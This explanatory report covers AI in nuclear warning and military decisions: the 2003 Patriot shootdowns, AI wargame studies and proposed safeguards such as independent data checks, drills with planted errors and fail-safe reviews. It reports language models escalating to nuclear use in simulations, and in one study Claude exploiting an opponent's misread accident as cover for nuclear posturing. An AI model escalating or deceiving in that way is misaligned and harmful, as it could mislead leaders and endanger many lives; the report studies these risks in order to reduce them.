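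The crew had about a minute to decide, and they thought the missile was coming for their own radar, so they might have died if they waited. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The crew also had less access to information from other units, because some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

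Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how an officer ordered the battery's launchers from standby to ready. The officer apparently did not intend to authorise a launch, but the battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready, without a separate order to fire.

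In between, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The pilot was also reacting to a warning, and had even less time to check whether the radar was friendly.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents in a 2005 report. It found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly and that air-defence units lacked good shared information about what was in the air. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war.

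Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With some 60 batteries deployed, the board thought batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so four million times, one error per two million observations would be enough to cause two shootdowns. Two of the 11 engagements (18%) were of friendly aircraft, even though errors were extremely rare per observation.

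The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, an army psychologist who spent years studying Patriot crews, doubted that having a human present would be enough. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that people are poor at monitoring a largely automatic system and stepping in at the right moment, and that crews need much better training for that role.

### Comparing the errors

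| Case | Input error | Machine error | Human check | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | None known | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | The analyst missed the error; officials caught it shortly before boarding | Unknown, but enough to get aircraft into the air |
| Minab school, 2026 | The target database was out of date | Unclear | Several reviews left the record unchanged | More than six years after the analyst's note |
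| Tornado, 2003 | No reply to the electronic query | Software classified an aircraft as a missile | The crew accepted the classification | About a minute |
| Hornet, 2003 | Possibly interference between radars | The system displayed a missile that did not exist | An officer readied the launchers, and the battery fired automatically | Very little |

Extra time helped only if someone used it to consult different information. The Tornado's crew needed either a little more time, for the plane's flight path to change, or a working link to people who knew where friendly aircraft were. Staff at Minab had years but kept consulting the same incorrect record. The officials who stopped the boarding had less time than the Minab staff, but they examined how the analyst had reached the conclusion.

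The right check also depends on where the error began. For the Chinese ship, someone could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest. Comparing an answer with its source would not have worked at Minab, because the database itself was wrong. Staff needed a recent image or the analyst's note from 2019.

All these cases became known because something went wrong, or nearly did, so they can't show whether people using machines make more errors than people working alone. The *Yinhe* and Belgrade cases suggest that some similar errors would have happened anyway. AI can still make matters worse by producing more conclusions than people have time to check and, according to one of CNN's sources, by letting people reach bad ideas faster.

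### What carries over to nuclear warning

Of these cases, the Patriot shootdowns most resemble a nuclear false alarm. The crews had minutes at most to judge whether an object was a missile, real attacks were rare among a huge number of harmless objects, and waiting seemed dangerous. A president who fears losing land-based missiles to an incoming strike faces similar pressure. But a Patriot crew could fire on its own authority, while a nuclear warning officer can only report an assessment.

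Nuclear warning centres also have much stricter procedures, including formal validation and comparison between different kinds of sensor. One battery with poor communications had little of this protection. One analyst's chatbot query seems very unlikely to produce a high-confidence missile warning, because sensors would have to report missiles too.

Officers have no equivalent of a second sensor for checking intelligence about an adversary's intentions. A report like the one on the Chinese ship could state that a nuclear-armed country was preparing to attack, and its readers might not know that AI had written it. In the earlier worked example, a crisis raised the chance that a sensor alarm meant a real attack from 1% to 50%. A false intelligence report could raise an officer's estimate just as much without making an attack any more likely. The officer would then misjudge an ordinary false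 alarm even if the satellites and radars were working perfectly.

Shanahan warns that AI in and around nuclear command may give leaders "false confidence" in their information. He therefore wants nuclear-armed states to examine AI both in nuclear command and in the conventional forces, sensors and intelligence systems around it. The case of the Chinese ship supports this wider review, because the mistake began in a special-operations command, not a missile-warning centre, but concerned nuclear weapons and could have caused a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state.

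Commanders could recall the aircraft and boarding teams, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A check that comes as late as the one on the Chinese ship would therefore help in a nuclear crisis only if leaders had ordered preparations but had not yet ordered a launch.

Combining data in one system can help or harm. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised Maven for replacing "eight or nine systems" with a single tool. Better-connected databases might have brought the 2019 note about the school to a commander's attention. But in June 1980, staff recognised the false alarm partly because different command posts saw different numbers. If every post had relied on one combined display, they would all have seen the same false attack, and staff would have had to check the separate sensor feeds to find the error.

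## Simulating crises with AI before decisions

The AI error about the Chinese ship concerned what an adversary was doing. Planners also want to know what an adversary would do next, and some hope to find out by having AI simulate a crisis in advance. A simulation can change what leaders expect of an adversary, and so how they interpret a warning, though it can't determine whether missiles are in the air.

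Military staff have long explored such questions in wargames, where people play the leaders in an invented conflict. Language models can now play some or all of the roles.

### How a simulation works

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents an early simulation that language models ran from start to finish.

1. The researchers wrote three opening scenarios: one with no conflict, one that followed an invasion and one that followed a cyberattack.
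2. They invented eight nations, each with a history and aims, and had copies of one language model play all eight.
3. On each turn, which stood for a day, every nation wrote out private reasoning and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. It could also send messages to other nations.
4. A separate model, GPT-3.5, described the consequences, which fed into the next turn.
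5. After 14 turns, the researchers scored how far the nations had escalated.

Researchers run such simulations many times because a language model's output is partly random. A planner or leader would then receive a summary, such as the share of runs that ended in nuclear use.

Each step involves a choice that can alter the result, and the fourth is easy to overlook. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that a model's words can determine both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. If GPT-3.5 tended to describe small moves as provocations, every simulation would drift towards war, whichever model played the nations.

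Simulations have three main uses, which depend to different degrees on predicting an adversary correctly.

| Use | Who sees the results | Time to check them | Need for accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training staff | Warning crews and advisers | Weeks | Low, because instructors decide what is really happening |
| Testing plans in peacetime | Planners | Weeks or months | Moderate |
| Advising in a live crisis | Commanders and leaders | Minutes to days | High |

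### How simulation could reduce errors

A simulation could suggest explanations that staff have overlooked. If Russian planners before 1995 had simulated a single rocket rising off Norway, one run might have involved a research launch and prompted them to ask how launch notices reached the radar crews. A run could be useful without being the most likely one, because people could check the idea themselves.

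Planners could also test how an adversary might interpret a move. For example, Soviet officers who noticed the American airborne command post taking off in June 1980 would not have known about the faulty chip. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built this kind of misunderstanding into simulated nuclear crises. The computer occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

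These accidents happened in 86% of Payne's games, and the models sometimes exploited them. In several games, Claude reasoned that an accident its opponent had taken for a deliberate move could provide cover for nuclear posturing. In another game, it recognised that each side might be misreading the other's defensive preparations as a first strike, and chose to de-escalate.

The third possibility is to rehearse false alarms. Instructors could simulate a warning caused by sunlight on clouds in one exercise, by a faulty circuit in the next and by a real attack in the third, while a language model played the other command posts on the conference call. They would need to include attack scenarios often enough that crews did not learn to dismiss every alarm. They would also have to keep the exercise data away from live displays, since a simulated attack caused the false alarm of November 1979.

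### The case for simulating an adversary

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, makes the most specific proposal. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he argues that the Pentagon should use AI to estimate how an adversary would respond, but opposes giving AI authority over targets or military courses of action.

In Peters's example, the United States is at war with China and considers destroying a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. An AI model has profiles of Chinese leaders, along with assumptions about China's objectives, its forces and how much it has at stake. It might then produce a forecast like this one, whose numbers Peters invented:

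| Chinese response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

Commanders would treat the forecast as a "single input" among several. They could also compare possible responses to a Chinese nuclear strike by how likely each was to end the conflict or provoke all-out war.

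Peters argues that nuclear strategy is mainly about anticipating an adversary's reactions in situations with little precedent, so if AI can do this better than people, "it's irresponsible not to use" it. The argument is strong if AI does predict better, but Peters offers no evidence that it does. Keay and Peters (2025) had earlier accepted in *Learning to Love the Bomb?* that conclusions about limited nuclear war must be provisional because nobody has fought one.

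*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, offers some support for simulating crises with AI. In its AI simulations, nuclear use was most plausible when a country's situation was critical but its survival was not at stake. The author reached similar conclusions through tabletop exercises with people and political and military analysis. The agreement is encouraging, but one person drew all three conclusions, so the same assumptions may have influenced each.

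The simulations also produced different endings to nuclear crises. In the RUSI runs, decisive victories were rare, and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. In Payne's, every game had a winner, usually by a knockout. Leaders would get very different ideas of what escalation could achieve depending on which set of results they saw.

### Early studies of escalation

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five escalated to some degree, and most did so even in the scenario with no initial conflict. They tended to start arms races, escalated in sudden and hard-to-predict ways, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

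Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their responses. The game had no nuclear options, so it provides little evidence about whether the models would have crossed the nuclear threshold.

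### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

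The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Tactical weapons are nuclear weapons for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic ones would strike the adversary's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
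| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule raised moves that were already extreme.

Press coverage and later essays often mention a 95% figure that can refer to two different results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for nuclear threats and signals. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report that tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95% of games. This fits the lower figures in the table, because a game counts if either side used the weapons.

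No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. The result is still worrying for anyone who wants a model's advice on whether to launch under attack, because a president making that decision would also face a deadline.

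### Different models and prompts

Jensen and colleagues asked simpler questions but many more of them. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country was deciding and how the prompt described the danger. They ran each version five times on each of eight models and collected about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They threatened to use them much more often, and the combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The combined rate averaged 31% when North Korea was the country deciding, compared with 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may reflect the countries' actual nuclear policies rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike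 raised the rate significantly for three models, by four to eight percentage points.

A model often gave different answers when given the same prompt again. All five of its answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Two officers who each asked the same model the same question once could therefore get very different advice. But greater consistency did not always mean more restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

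*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a more extreme test. Nine models advised the only country with nuclear weapons during the last round of a board game, which the country was supposed to win. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model faced three situations in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. The table shows how often five of the models launched.

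| Model | Losing (English) | Level (English) | Winning (English) | Winning (Japanese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The other four models launched in most runs, whatever the language. For Claude Sonnet, the language of its reasoning seemed to matter more than the language of the question. When the prompt was already in English, adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93% when it was winning. A planner who added that instruction for convenience would have no reason to expect this effect.

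These rates show how much a result can depend on details that seem irrelevant. They don't indicate how often the models would recommend a strike in a real crisis, because the game rewards launching and rules out retaliation.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare its behaviour across different designs.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
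|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long game with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Final move, told to win, no retaliation possible (English) | 100% of runs |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted, because a long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. Games without a deadline averaged 22 turns. A model that used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns would use them at least once in about 35% of games of that length, so game length could easily account for the 17%. Games with a deadline averaged 11 turns, and the same model would use nuclear weapons in only about 20% of them, so game length cannot explain the 100%.

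The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and their developers have since released others. Researchers have observed escalation in models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models don't escalate. But the rates vary too much to predict how a new model would behave, so anyone who wanted to use one would have to test that version with their intended prompts.

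### Why the models escalate

Panda and Reddie blame the texts that the models were trained on. Classic works on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

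League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate because of how the games are designed. In their own game, two AI players with a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one of them, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. The players could also write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a list. With only a few runs of each version, League and Dawson could not separate the effect of the objective from the effect of letting players write their own moves. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to do so.

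The other studies suggest that both explanations are partly right. Jensen and colleagues' models chose from a list and almost never used nuclear weapons, so a list of options is not enough to cause nuclear use. Touchent told the models to win, and they often launched, which fits League and Dawson's suspicion about objectives. The model matters too, because with identical instructions, Claude Haiku launched in 10% of runs when losing and GPT-5.2 launched in all of them.

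### What a thousand runs can prove

Suppose a planner runs Peters's Hainan scenario 1,000 times and China attacks Guam with a nuclear weapon in 100 of the runs. The 95% margin of error is about two percentage points, so the planner might report a chance of 8–12%. That range estimates how often this model produces such an attack with this prompt. If the true chance were 1% and the model produced attacks ten times too often, a million runs would only bring the estimate closer to 10%.

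League and Dawson compare running one model many times to weighing the same steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. All runs of one model share its faults, so agreement among a thousand runs should not count as a thousand separate opinions. Using models from different developers would help somewhat, but they have probably learned from many of the same books on nuclear strategy.

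Checking the forecast against real events is even harder. Peters's example gives a 12% chance of some kind of nuclear response. To conclude with 95% confidence that this was too high, researchers would need to observe about 24 comparable attacks on Chinese bases without a nuclear response, and no such attacks have occurred. Researchers would learn little from a single attack. If China responded with conventional weapons, the evidence would favour a model that had given that response a 68% chance over one that had given it 34%, but only by two to one.

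Past crises are a poor test of AI models because the training data includes accounts of how those crises ended. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model could therefore "predict" the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis from its training data and still be useless in a new crisis.

Payne's games do allow each model's forecasts to be checked against what its opponent did. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. That error is nearly twice the 45-point gap between major conventional operations and nuclear signalling. In games with deadlines, the models' errors were sometimes much worse. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a strategic strike, but it predicted only a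 threat and lost to such a strike. The models were also forecasting the actions of other language models, and a human leader might be harder or easier to predict.

### The limits of human wargames

No one can check a human wargame against a real nuclear war either. League and Dawson add that players' backgrounds and moods vary, that games push people to act when real leaders might wait, and that organisers can rarely afford enough games for reliable statistics. AI games are much cheaper, and their designers can control what information each player receives.

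Human players have different biases, so averaging over many players removes some of them. The organisers can also choose players who resemble real advisers. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recruited people with at least ten years of national-security experience to play wargames about AI in nuclear crises. After a game, players can explain what they noticed and why they acted, which Panda and Reddie consider essential. A model can also generate reasons, but these may not be what determined its choice.

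A single wargame with human players can have a lot of influence. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983 and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that escalation could be controlled. The lesson was probably a good one, but one game was weak evidence for it, and a badly designed game could have been just as persuasive that escalation was controllable.

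Panda and Reddie therefore argue that games between AI models show how the models behave, not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson reply that the models are worth studying in their own right, because people and AI may make future decisions together. Both positions are reasonable, but neither supports using an AI-only game to forecast what Chinese or Russian leaders would do.

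### Training, planning and live advice

Training has the best support of the three uses. Instructors know whether each simulated alarm is real, so they can measure how often a crew judges alarms correctly and correct mistakes afterwards. A model might invent an implausible adversary, which could waste an exercise or teach a bad habit, but experienced staff can review the scenario beforehand. Practice with failures also seemed to help in aviation and in the online nuclear experiment. The support is indirect because none of the studies described here tested whether AI-run exercises improve how missile-warning crews perform.

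Panda and Reddie recommend using AI in peacetime planning to draft scenarios, check them for inconsistencies, suggest how an adversary might respond and find patterns in the notes from human games. Planners have time to reject bad suggestions, and even an unlikely one may expose a gap in a plan. The percentages from simulated crises deserve much less weight. Matlin goes further and argues that no wargame involving language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe enough for that use. For now, Matlin would use these games to stress-test AI advisers.

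Using AI for live advice during a crisis has the weakest support. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Payne's models wrote about 2,400 words per turn, which would take roughly ten minutes to read. A president would have less time than that to deliberate after a missile warning, and so would have to rely on a summary, with no time to check whether a different prompt would have reversed the advice.

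Peters's examples concern a war that might last for days or weeks, so commanders would have time to question the results and consult specialists on China. They still could not find out whether an estimated 10% chance of a nuclear attack on Guam should have been 1% or 30%. The specialists could, however, assess a list of possible Chinese reactions without percentages.

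## Safeguards in design, testing and government policy

Designers can limit the harm from an AI program's mistakes by choosing what data it reads, what answers it may give and when an officer sees them. Governments can require tests and outside reviews before anyone relies on the program, and promise one another to keep people in control. No public study has tested these measures on nuclear warning crews, so the evidence comes from past false alarms, clinics, airports and online experiments.

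### Separate data for the check

An AI check loses most of its value if it shares a fault with the sensors. The most direct remedy is to give it data that does not pass through the equipment it is checking. In November 1979, staff could reject the simulated attack on NORAD's display because satellites and coastal radars also sent their data to the Pentagon directly. A program connected only to the display would have had no other data to compare with what it showed.

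Higgins argues that decision-makers should always be able to check an AI's conclusions against independent sources, and that the warning system must still work if the AI fails. The second requirement means keeping enough trained staff to run the system without AI, which reduces the savings that made AI attractive.

A program that uses separate live data is still not an independent check if its training data came from the sensor it is checking. If developers label old satellite tracks as real or false according to what operators decided at the time, a program trained on those labels will learn the operators' mistakes. The developers would need labels from another source, such as other countries' launch announcements.

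Engineers can test whether the channels are separate by putting false data into one and seeing whether the AI's reading of the other changes. The main costs are extra links and computers, which governments don't always want to pay for. NORAD got a separate test centre only after the 1979 alarm. Keeping the channels separate also means losing the benefits of pooling raw data.

### Searching for reasons to doubt

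Developers could also restrict the program to looking for innocent explanations for a warning. It would search for a launch notice, a test schedule, sunlight at the wrong angle or a mismatch between two displays, and show the officer what it found. An officer can check a launch notice much faster than a conclusion that an attack is real.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sensors report an attack during a crisis and there is a 50% chance that it is real. The program finds an innocent explanation for half of all false alarms, but also wrongly finds one for 1 in 1,000 real attacks. If it finds an explanation, the chance of attack falls to about 0.2%. If it finds nothing, the chance rises only to about 67%. The program can therefore do much more to calm a false alarm than to strengthen one.

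This protection weakens as the program improves. If the program could explain 99% of false alarms, its failure to explain an alarm would multiply the odds of a real attack by about 100, and officers would reasonably treat that failure as confirmation. Any fault that stopped the program from finding explanations would then be as dangerous as a false confirmation.

There is little direct evidence for this design. In Palod and colleagues' experiment on explanations, people who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer wrong answers, but the difference could have been chance. Research on human groups suggests another difficulty. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people told to argue against the majority did less to stimulate original thinking than people who really disagreed. Officers might similarly learn to discount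 a program that always raises doubts.

The most serious risk is a missed attack. An adversary could announce a space launch as cover for a missile strike, and the program would find the announcement. Staff should therefore check whether the announced launch fits the actual track before they dismiss the warning.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

If an officer records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, that answer cannot influence the judgement, and commanders receive two separate opinions. This addresses automation bias and makes commanders less likely to count the same opinion twice.

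Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested the idea in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation or a statement of its uncertainty. Others had to give their own answer first, wait for the suggestion or click to request it. These last three groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than the others, though they still followed some. They least liked the designs that most reduced this error. The measures helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a warning centre could not count on every officer benefiting equally.

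In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer apparently made people more attached to it. In missile warning, this attachment would help officers reject the AI's errors, but it would also make them less likely to correct their own.

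The radiologists who answered first did not take longer overall, which is encouraging for a job with so little time. Warning teams already rate their confidence in a threat as none, medium or high, so an officer could enter a first rating in seconds. A deliberate wait would be harder to justify, because in Blair's timeline the teams have only about three minutes.

Commanders could also use the record later to check whether the AI was helping. Suppose officers changed their rating after seeing the AI's answer in 100 exercises. If 80 changes corrected an error and 20 introduced one, the AI was helping. If the split was 50–50, officers were following it without being able to tell when it was right. Commanders can't tell these cases apart if they keep only the final rating.

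### Showing the data and where it came from

Raw data and provenance records help when the AI's answer looks sound but rests on a test file, an old database entry or one source repeated three times. After the 1980 alarms, NORAD added an early safeguard of this kind, a screen that showed what other command posts were receiving.

Displaying the data does not ensure that anyone looks at it. In the simulated cockpit, students followed most of the program's wrong prompts even though gauges with the correct readings were on the same screen. A better display might show only the conflict. For example, "Satellite: 200 missiles. Radar: none, working normally" takes a few seconds to read, while full readings from both sensors could take minutes.

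Shanahan proposes that, at a minimum, US leaders require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI, which produces text or images, contributes to intelligence assessments used in planning nuclear options. Such a label would have warned the commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship in 2026. The rule would take little effort to adopt, but it depends on every author along the way keeping the label. The label could also become meaningless once nearly all reports involved some AI. A useful label would describe what the AI did, because correcting grammar and identifying nuclear cargo are very different tasks.

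Secrecy can also prevent a warning officer from judging the source behind a report. If an intelligence agency refuses to show the source, the officer can see only that it exists.

### Letting the program answer "unknown"

A program that must choose between "attack" and "no attack" will give an answer even when the data does not support one. Developers can let it answer "unknown" and pass the case to a person, usually by setting a minimum confidence for the other two answers.

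Letting a program decline to answer when it is unsure can remove many errors. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv cut an image classifier's error rate to 2% on a standard set of photographs by letting it decline to answer for about 40% of them. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the classifier's top five guesses.

Abstaining could also reduce the harm from a shared fault. In the earlier worked example, the AI could not tell half of all false alarms from real attacks, so its confirmation raised the chance of attack from 1% to only 2%. Suppose it instead answered "unknown" for half of real attacks and half of false alarms, including every case affected by the fault. Its remaining confirmations would raise the chance to 49%, and "unknown" would leave it at 1%.

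The program would have to recognise which cases it could not judge, which is what current methods do worst. Su and colleagues found that image classifiers remained fairly confident about subtypes that were not in their training data, even though their accuracy fell sharply. A missile classifier might likewise label a familiar missile behind cloud "unknown" but confidently misjudge a new one.

Staff also need a rule for what to do when the program answers "unknown". If they treat that answer as "no attack", they will miss any real attack the program labels that way, and if they treat it as a reason for alarm, a broken sensor could raise the alert level. The safest rule is to proceed as if the AI were not there, which again requires people who can still check the data themselves.

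### Drills with planted errors

People are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Airports test screeners by using software to insert the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then telling them afterwards that it was a test. A warning centre could plant AI errors in the same way, for instance by having the program confirm a recorded false alarm or dismiss a recorded launch. Managers would learn how often crews catch the program's mistakes, and crews would get practice at catching them.

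Instructors would also have to include surprising AI verdicts that are correct. If every surprising verdict in a drill is a planted error, crews will learn to overrule the AI whenever it surprises them, even though the correct verdict in a real attack would probably surprise everyone.

Drills need many cases to measure a crew's success rate precisely. If a crew catches 18 of 20 planted errors, its true success rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. A crew that expects a drill may also be more alert than usual, which would raise its score.

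As the 1979 false alarm showed, test data should be kept on computers with no connection to the live warning network. This makes it harder to surprise crews with tests, but mixing tests into live work, as airports do, would be reckless here. A crew that mistook a test for a real attack could prompt a nuclear response, while the same mistake at an airport leads only to a bag search.

### Independent reviews and a framework for testing

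The Nuclear Threat Initiative uses the term "fail-safe reviews" for comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well nuclear weapons and related systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. Specialists credit that review with the code-controlled locks that the Navy later fitted to its missile submarines. Congress ordered another review in the defence act for 2022.

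Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind the earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Williams also points out that the people who build the most advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need expertise in both fields.

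Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and the Federation of American Scientists puts the number of NC3 components at over 200. If one team spent a week reviewing each component, it would need almost four years, and developers would have updated much of the software by then. Reviewers would have to start with the systems that supply data for missile warning and insist on new tests after each update.

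The Federation's memo proposes something more routine, a standard risk assessment for any AI that the United States puts into NC3 or uses to maintain its warheads. It would cover three kinds of risk:

| Risk | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| The model presents false content with confidence | Measure its errors under many realistic conditions, using data like that in its intended job, some of it secret |
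| People rely on it too much | Test it with operators in near-real conditions, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure |
| An adversary tampers with it | Attack it with known methods and observe how both the model and its operators respond |

The second test, a trial with tired warning officers, is the most valuable addition. Most experiments on automation bias used students, online volunteers or doctors, so this trial would answer a question that the public evidence leaves open. The third test is also well designed, because a tampered program may do no harm if its operators notice.

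Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration (which maintains the warheads), the research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves military requirements for nuclear weapons and now has no members who specialise in AI.

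Under this plan, people with access to the secret data would assess the tools, but Strategic Command would be assessing tools that it wants to use. An independent fail-safe review could correct for that. The memo also sets no pass mark and includes no test for whether the AI's errors overlap with those of the sensors it checks. An AI could therefore do well on all three tests and still add very little to a warning.

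### Numerical limits on failure

Chatham House asks how much error people are willing to tolerate from AI in nuclear decisions, but does not suggest a figure. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan (2024) propose borrowing from the regulation of nuclear power. Governments would set a numerical safety goal for the whole command system, whatever technology it used, and then estimate whether the system met it.

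Nuclear weapons already have numerical safety limits. Since 1968, American designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire. Engineers calculate these probabilities from a few simple safety devices whose physics they understand, rather than by testing huge numbers of warheads. A neural network has no comparable set of simple parts, so they can't calculate its failure rate the same way.

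A limit for warning could apply to the yearly chance of a mistaken launch. In a simple model where leaders launch only if the AI confirms the attack, this is roughly:

**serious false alarms per year × chance that the AI confirms one × chance that a leader then launches**

Suppose the limit is one in a million a year and there is one serious false alarm a year. The table shows how accurate the AI would have to be. It also uses the rule of three to show how many serious false alarms the AI would have to reject without a failure to demonstrate that accuracy with 95% confidence.

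| Chance that a leader launches on a confirmed false alarm | Highest acceptable rate of false confirmation | Alarms needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 300 |

Collecting even 300 serious alarms would take about 350 years at NORAD's rate from 1977 to 1983. Simulated alarms could make up the number, but nobody can be sure that they resemble real ones. An even bigger problem is that nobody can measure how a leader would respond to a convincing false alarm, so an official could make almost any AI comply on paper by assuming a cautious president.

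Experience with nuclear power also suggests treating calculated risks with care. American regulators aim for less than one accident with serious core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. Worldwide, five reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima have had such accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000. Only one of the five was in the United States, so this is not a fair test of the American goal. But the same tsunami caused three of the five accidents, and a calculation that assumes independent failures leaves out such shared causes.

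A government would also need a limit on missed attacks. Otherwise a developer could meet the first limit with a program that rejected every warning.

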